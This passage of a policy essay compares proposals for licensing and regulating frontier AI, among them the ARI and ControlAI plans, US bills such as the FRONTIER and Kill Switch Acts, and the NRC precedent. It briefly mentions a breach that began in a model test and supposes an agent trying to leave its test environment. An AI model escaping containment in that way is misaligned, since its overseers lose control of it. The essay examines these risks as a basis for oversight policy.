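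Sunstein would like the commission to be independent but doubts that Congress can still make it so. As a substitute, a president could publicly promise to remove members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, though breaking it might hurt the president politically. Sunstein leaves open two of the biggest questions, funding by AI companies and licensing.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress from California, has proposed an agency patterned on the NRC. A close copy would license AI models through a commission and get most of its funding from industry fees.

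Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a more detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August. It would have the federal government set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. Existing state laws require companies to publish these frameworks but do not ensure that they are adequate. The plan covers developers that have started a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

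Government examiners would check whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. If a private testing industry developed, accredited firms could take over much of the checking, but only the government could judge whether a framework was adequate. The plan covers models that companies use internally as well as those they release, so it would apply to a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

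In an emergency, ARI would let senior officials halt development, internal use or release. An order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If examiners found on a Friday evening that an agent was trying to leave its test environment, officials could stop it that night, and government lawyers would have until Monday evening to file their case. This combines quick action with an outside check better than Anthropic's October bill does, though 72 hours is very little time to assemble technical evidence.

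The ARI plan is not quite a licensing scheme, because a company would not need permission for each model. Its framework would, however, have to set out when the company must stop. If the company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further work would halt until they settled the dispute. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### A British licensing regulator

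ControlAI, a campaign group, goes furthest. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the UK AI Security Institute into a statutory regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It would issue three kinds of licence:

- a training licence for models above 10²⁵ operations, which would require plans for reducing risks and shutting the system down;
- a compute licence for cloud services and data centres above 10¹⁷ operations per second, which would have to track their hardware and check their customers;
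- an application licence for developers that build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they add no significant capability.

A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model. The proposal would also ban AI systems with certain capabilities outright, including those that surpass human intelligence in general tasks or improve other AI systems.

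The threshold for data centres looks low. A cluster at the threshold of 10¹⁷ operations per second would have to run continuously for 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to train one model that needed a licence. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, could reach the threshold, so universities and small companies might need licences for clusters that could not produce a frontier model in any practical time. The threshold might still help officials notice a company combining many small sites.

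The ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems would affect the largest companies more. Amodei writes that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies, so the ban could make their normal way of working illegal in Britain. ControlAI would presumably welcome that, since it regards uncontrolled development as a threat to human survival. But a government that wanted only safer testing would have to drop the ban or define it much more narrowly.

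In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for a single AI regulator, as part of a wide-ranging AI bill. To protect rights, this regulator would have to deal with police surveillance and unfair decisions about benefits as well as dangerous frontier models. It would supervise far more organisations than the regulator ControlAI proposes, and might give the handful of frontier developers only a small share of its attention.

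### Bills in Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). When they take over in January, they will be able to pass bills through the House without Republican votes, but they will normally need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Crowell & Moring therefore sees openings for bipartisan AI laws but considers their scope and timing very uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

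The main bipartisan bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, this official would make rules, receive incident reports and license the private verifiers that check models. The official would not license the models themselves.

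An Under Secretary who owes the job to a minister has no formal independence. The July bill also gave the office very little structure. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the post, although the new official would have to complete several sets of rules within 180 days. Even an established agency would find that deadline difficult to meet.

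The bill's future is uncertain. Trahan released a new outline on 19 November that would preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal rules, and add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help to build new ones. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him.

Putting the new official in the Commerce Department also became more controversial that month. Lawmakers criticised Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, for not acting earlier against Megaspeed, a company suspected of smuggling advanced chips to China. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and it placed trade restrictions on the company on 23 November. The dispute concerns chips rather than models, but it should make Congress wary of asking one department both to promote exports and to control a sensitive technology.

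Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with a Republican two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a powerful AI system in an emergency, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying the order. It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test with an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have applied to the event that prompted it.

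Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has published a framework that would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, modelled on national bank charters. A National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would approve smaller companies. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and every charter would come up for renewal after ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

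Leading frontier developers are worth far more than $1 billion, so politicians would decide on the companies that matter most for safety, and the specialist authority would decide on the rest. Independent regulators are usually set up to do the opposite, by taking important decisions away from politicians. Members of Congress could openly debate whether a company should exist, but they could also trade their votes for a new data centre in their district. The framework also requires federal approval before high-risk systems are released, which is closer to conventional licensing.

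In early December there was still no consensus on which ideas would reach a final law, or even on whether Congress needed a new AI committee, according to AP. Experience in the states suggests that the weaker bills are more likely to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law.

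### The proposals compared

The table covers six published designs and, based on press reports, the Bessent plan. "Not stated" means that the proposal does not answer the question.

| Proposal | Legal form | Who dismisses the leaders | Ministers' powers | Functions covered | Who assesses | Who pays | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic, June | Government agency, unnamed | Not stated | Not stated | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research; security of weights | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a public agency | Not stated for the agency; pooled or public money possible for evaluators | Several options, from direct bans to lawsuits |
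| Hassabis, July | Self-regulatory body or public-private partnership | Not stated | Federal oversight; agency and powers not stated | Cyber, biological and other severe risks; deception | The body, with agencies and national laboratories | Mostly industry | None at first; later, models must pass to enter the US market |
| Bessent plan, July | Regulator on the FINRA model | Not public | Would report to the SEC | Frontier models; details not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
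| Thomas, July | Private non-profit body under a Commerce agency | Its own board | Supervisor approves rules and budget, and can veto new governors | Data, training, internal use, release and monitoring | The body's own staff | Levy on computing providers | Yes, through required tests; supervisor handles major suspensions |
| Sunstein, September | Five-member commission | Probably the president, who might promise to require cause | Possible duty to consult ministers | AI risks in general; no list | Not stated, though the commission could investigate | Possibly AI companies | Emergency orders; licensing left open |
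| ARI, August | One federal agency or several | Not stated | Named senior officials can order emergency halts | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated research, manipulation, loss of control | Government examiners, later joined by accredited firms | Source of agency funding not stated; developers pay private verifiers through a public fund | Yes, for 72 hours, then through a court |
| ControlAI | Statutory regulator under a ministry | Not stated | Not stated | Training, data centres, applications and banned capabilities | The regulator, with scientific advisers | Not stated | Yes, by refusing a licence or ordering a shutdown |

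The proposals are most detailed about which risks to test for and least detailed about who controls the regulator. Only Sunstein and Thomas deal with dismissal. Under the American plans that leave it out, the president would probably have the power to dismiss by default. ControlAI calls its regulator independent but puts it under a minister, without saying how long its board would serve or what instructions the minister could give. The British government could then appoint a board that shared its wish for fast approvals, and dismiss the board's members if they changed their minds.

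### Slow approvals and new companies

Opponents of licensing argue that even a well-designed body would delay useful products. Some of their best evidence is in Amodei's own essay. He reports that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval, and he wants simpler rules so that AI-designed drugs do not face the same delays. He thinks this is consistent with his position on AI regulation because AI is developing much faster than the rules that govern it, whereas medicine already has strict rules.

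The 30-day review that Hassabis proposes is much shorter, but developers and their customers would still lose something by waiting. If a company expected a new model to bring in $12 billion in its first year, a 30-day wait would postpone roughly $1 billion of sales. A hospital might wait another month for better software to read scans, or a bank for a tool that finds weaknesses in its computers before criminals do. Reviews could also take much longer than planned if several developers applied at once.

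Whether the delay is worth it depends on how often the tests find something serious. If one review in 50 prevented a disaster costing $100 billion, the expected benefit would be $2 billion per review, which would easily justify postponing $1 billion of sales. If the figure were one in 10,000, the expected benefit would be only $10 million. Nobody has enough experience with frontier models to know which figure is closer, and this is one of the points on which supporters and opponents disagree.

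Opponents also say that licensing protects large companies from new competitors. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to deal with a complicated process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Evidence for this concern comes from medical devices. In a 2017 study, the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to the American regulator waited about seven months longer for approval than the next company. Small firms were less likely to be first in a new category, probably in part because they could not afford the wait.

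Most of the AI proposals exempt small developers to avoid this. Anthropic's thresholds apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. The exemption helps a start-up while it is small, but its compliance costs jump when it passes a threshold. A company with $490 million in revenue might delay a new product to avoid the full set of audits. Legislators could reduce this problem by introducing the duties gradually as a company grows.

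Thomas's plan would make an American company responsible for testing any foreign open model it uses, unless the government had already cleared the model. Developers of open models would probably lose many users to licensed products from large developers. That might be good for safety, but it would also reduce competition, which supporters of licensing should count as a disadvantage.

### Did the NRC stop nuclear construction?

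Critics of licensing often cite the NRC as proof that a safety regulator can destroy an industry. President Trump's order of May 2025 stated that the United States had authorised 133 later-completed reactors between 1954 and 1978, but that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since then had started commercial operation.

The timing does not fit the claim very well. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, the year the NRC opened. Growth in electricity use had fallen sharply after the oil crisis, while interest rates and construction costs were rising, so utilities needed fewer plants and could afford fewer. The NRC also gave construction permits in 1976 to Palo Verde in Arizona and Seabrook in New Hampshire, and both plants are still running.

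Regulation did make reactors more expensive. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required changes to plants that were already under construction. Workers had to redo finished work, and the delays added interest costs. In a 2020 study of American construction costs, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Some of the extra supervision may itself have been a response to regulation. They also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of this increase.

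The strongest evidence against the claim comes from licences that companies did not use. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC approved the construction and operation of 14 large reactors. Only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, have started up, about seven years late and at a cost of more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The owners of two more, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, spent about $9 billion before giving up in 2017, after the company that designed the reactors went bankrupt. Most of the other projects never began serious construction, largely because natural gas had become cheap. The NRC had approved all of these reactors, so its refusal cannot be why the companies did not build them.

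France had similar trouble under a different regulator. The Flamanville 3 reactor in Normandy connected to the grid in December 2024, 12 years late. Poor welding and inexperienced suppliers caused many of the delays. The French regulator made the operator repair welds that a more lenient regulator might have accepted, but it did not cause the faults.

The critics have a stronger case about the cost of applying for approval. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application. The NRC accepted the application for review in 2017 and finished certifying the design in 2023. NuScale's first customers cancelled their project later that year because the expected price of its electricity had risen by more than half. A quicker review might have let construction begin before some of those price rises,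 and a smaller company could not have paid for the application. The NRC probably kept some companies from trying to build reactors, though it was not the only thing that stopped nuclear construction.
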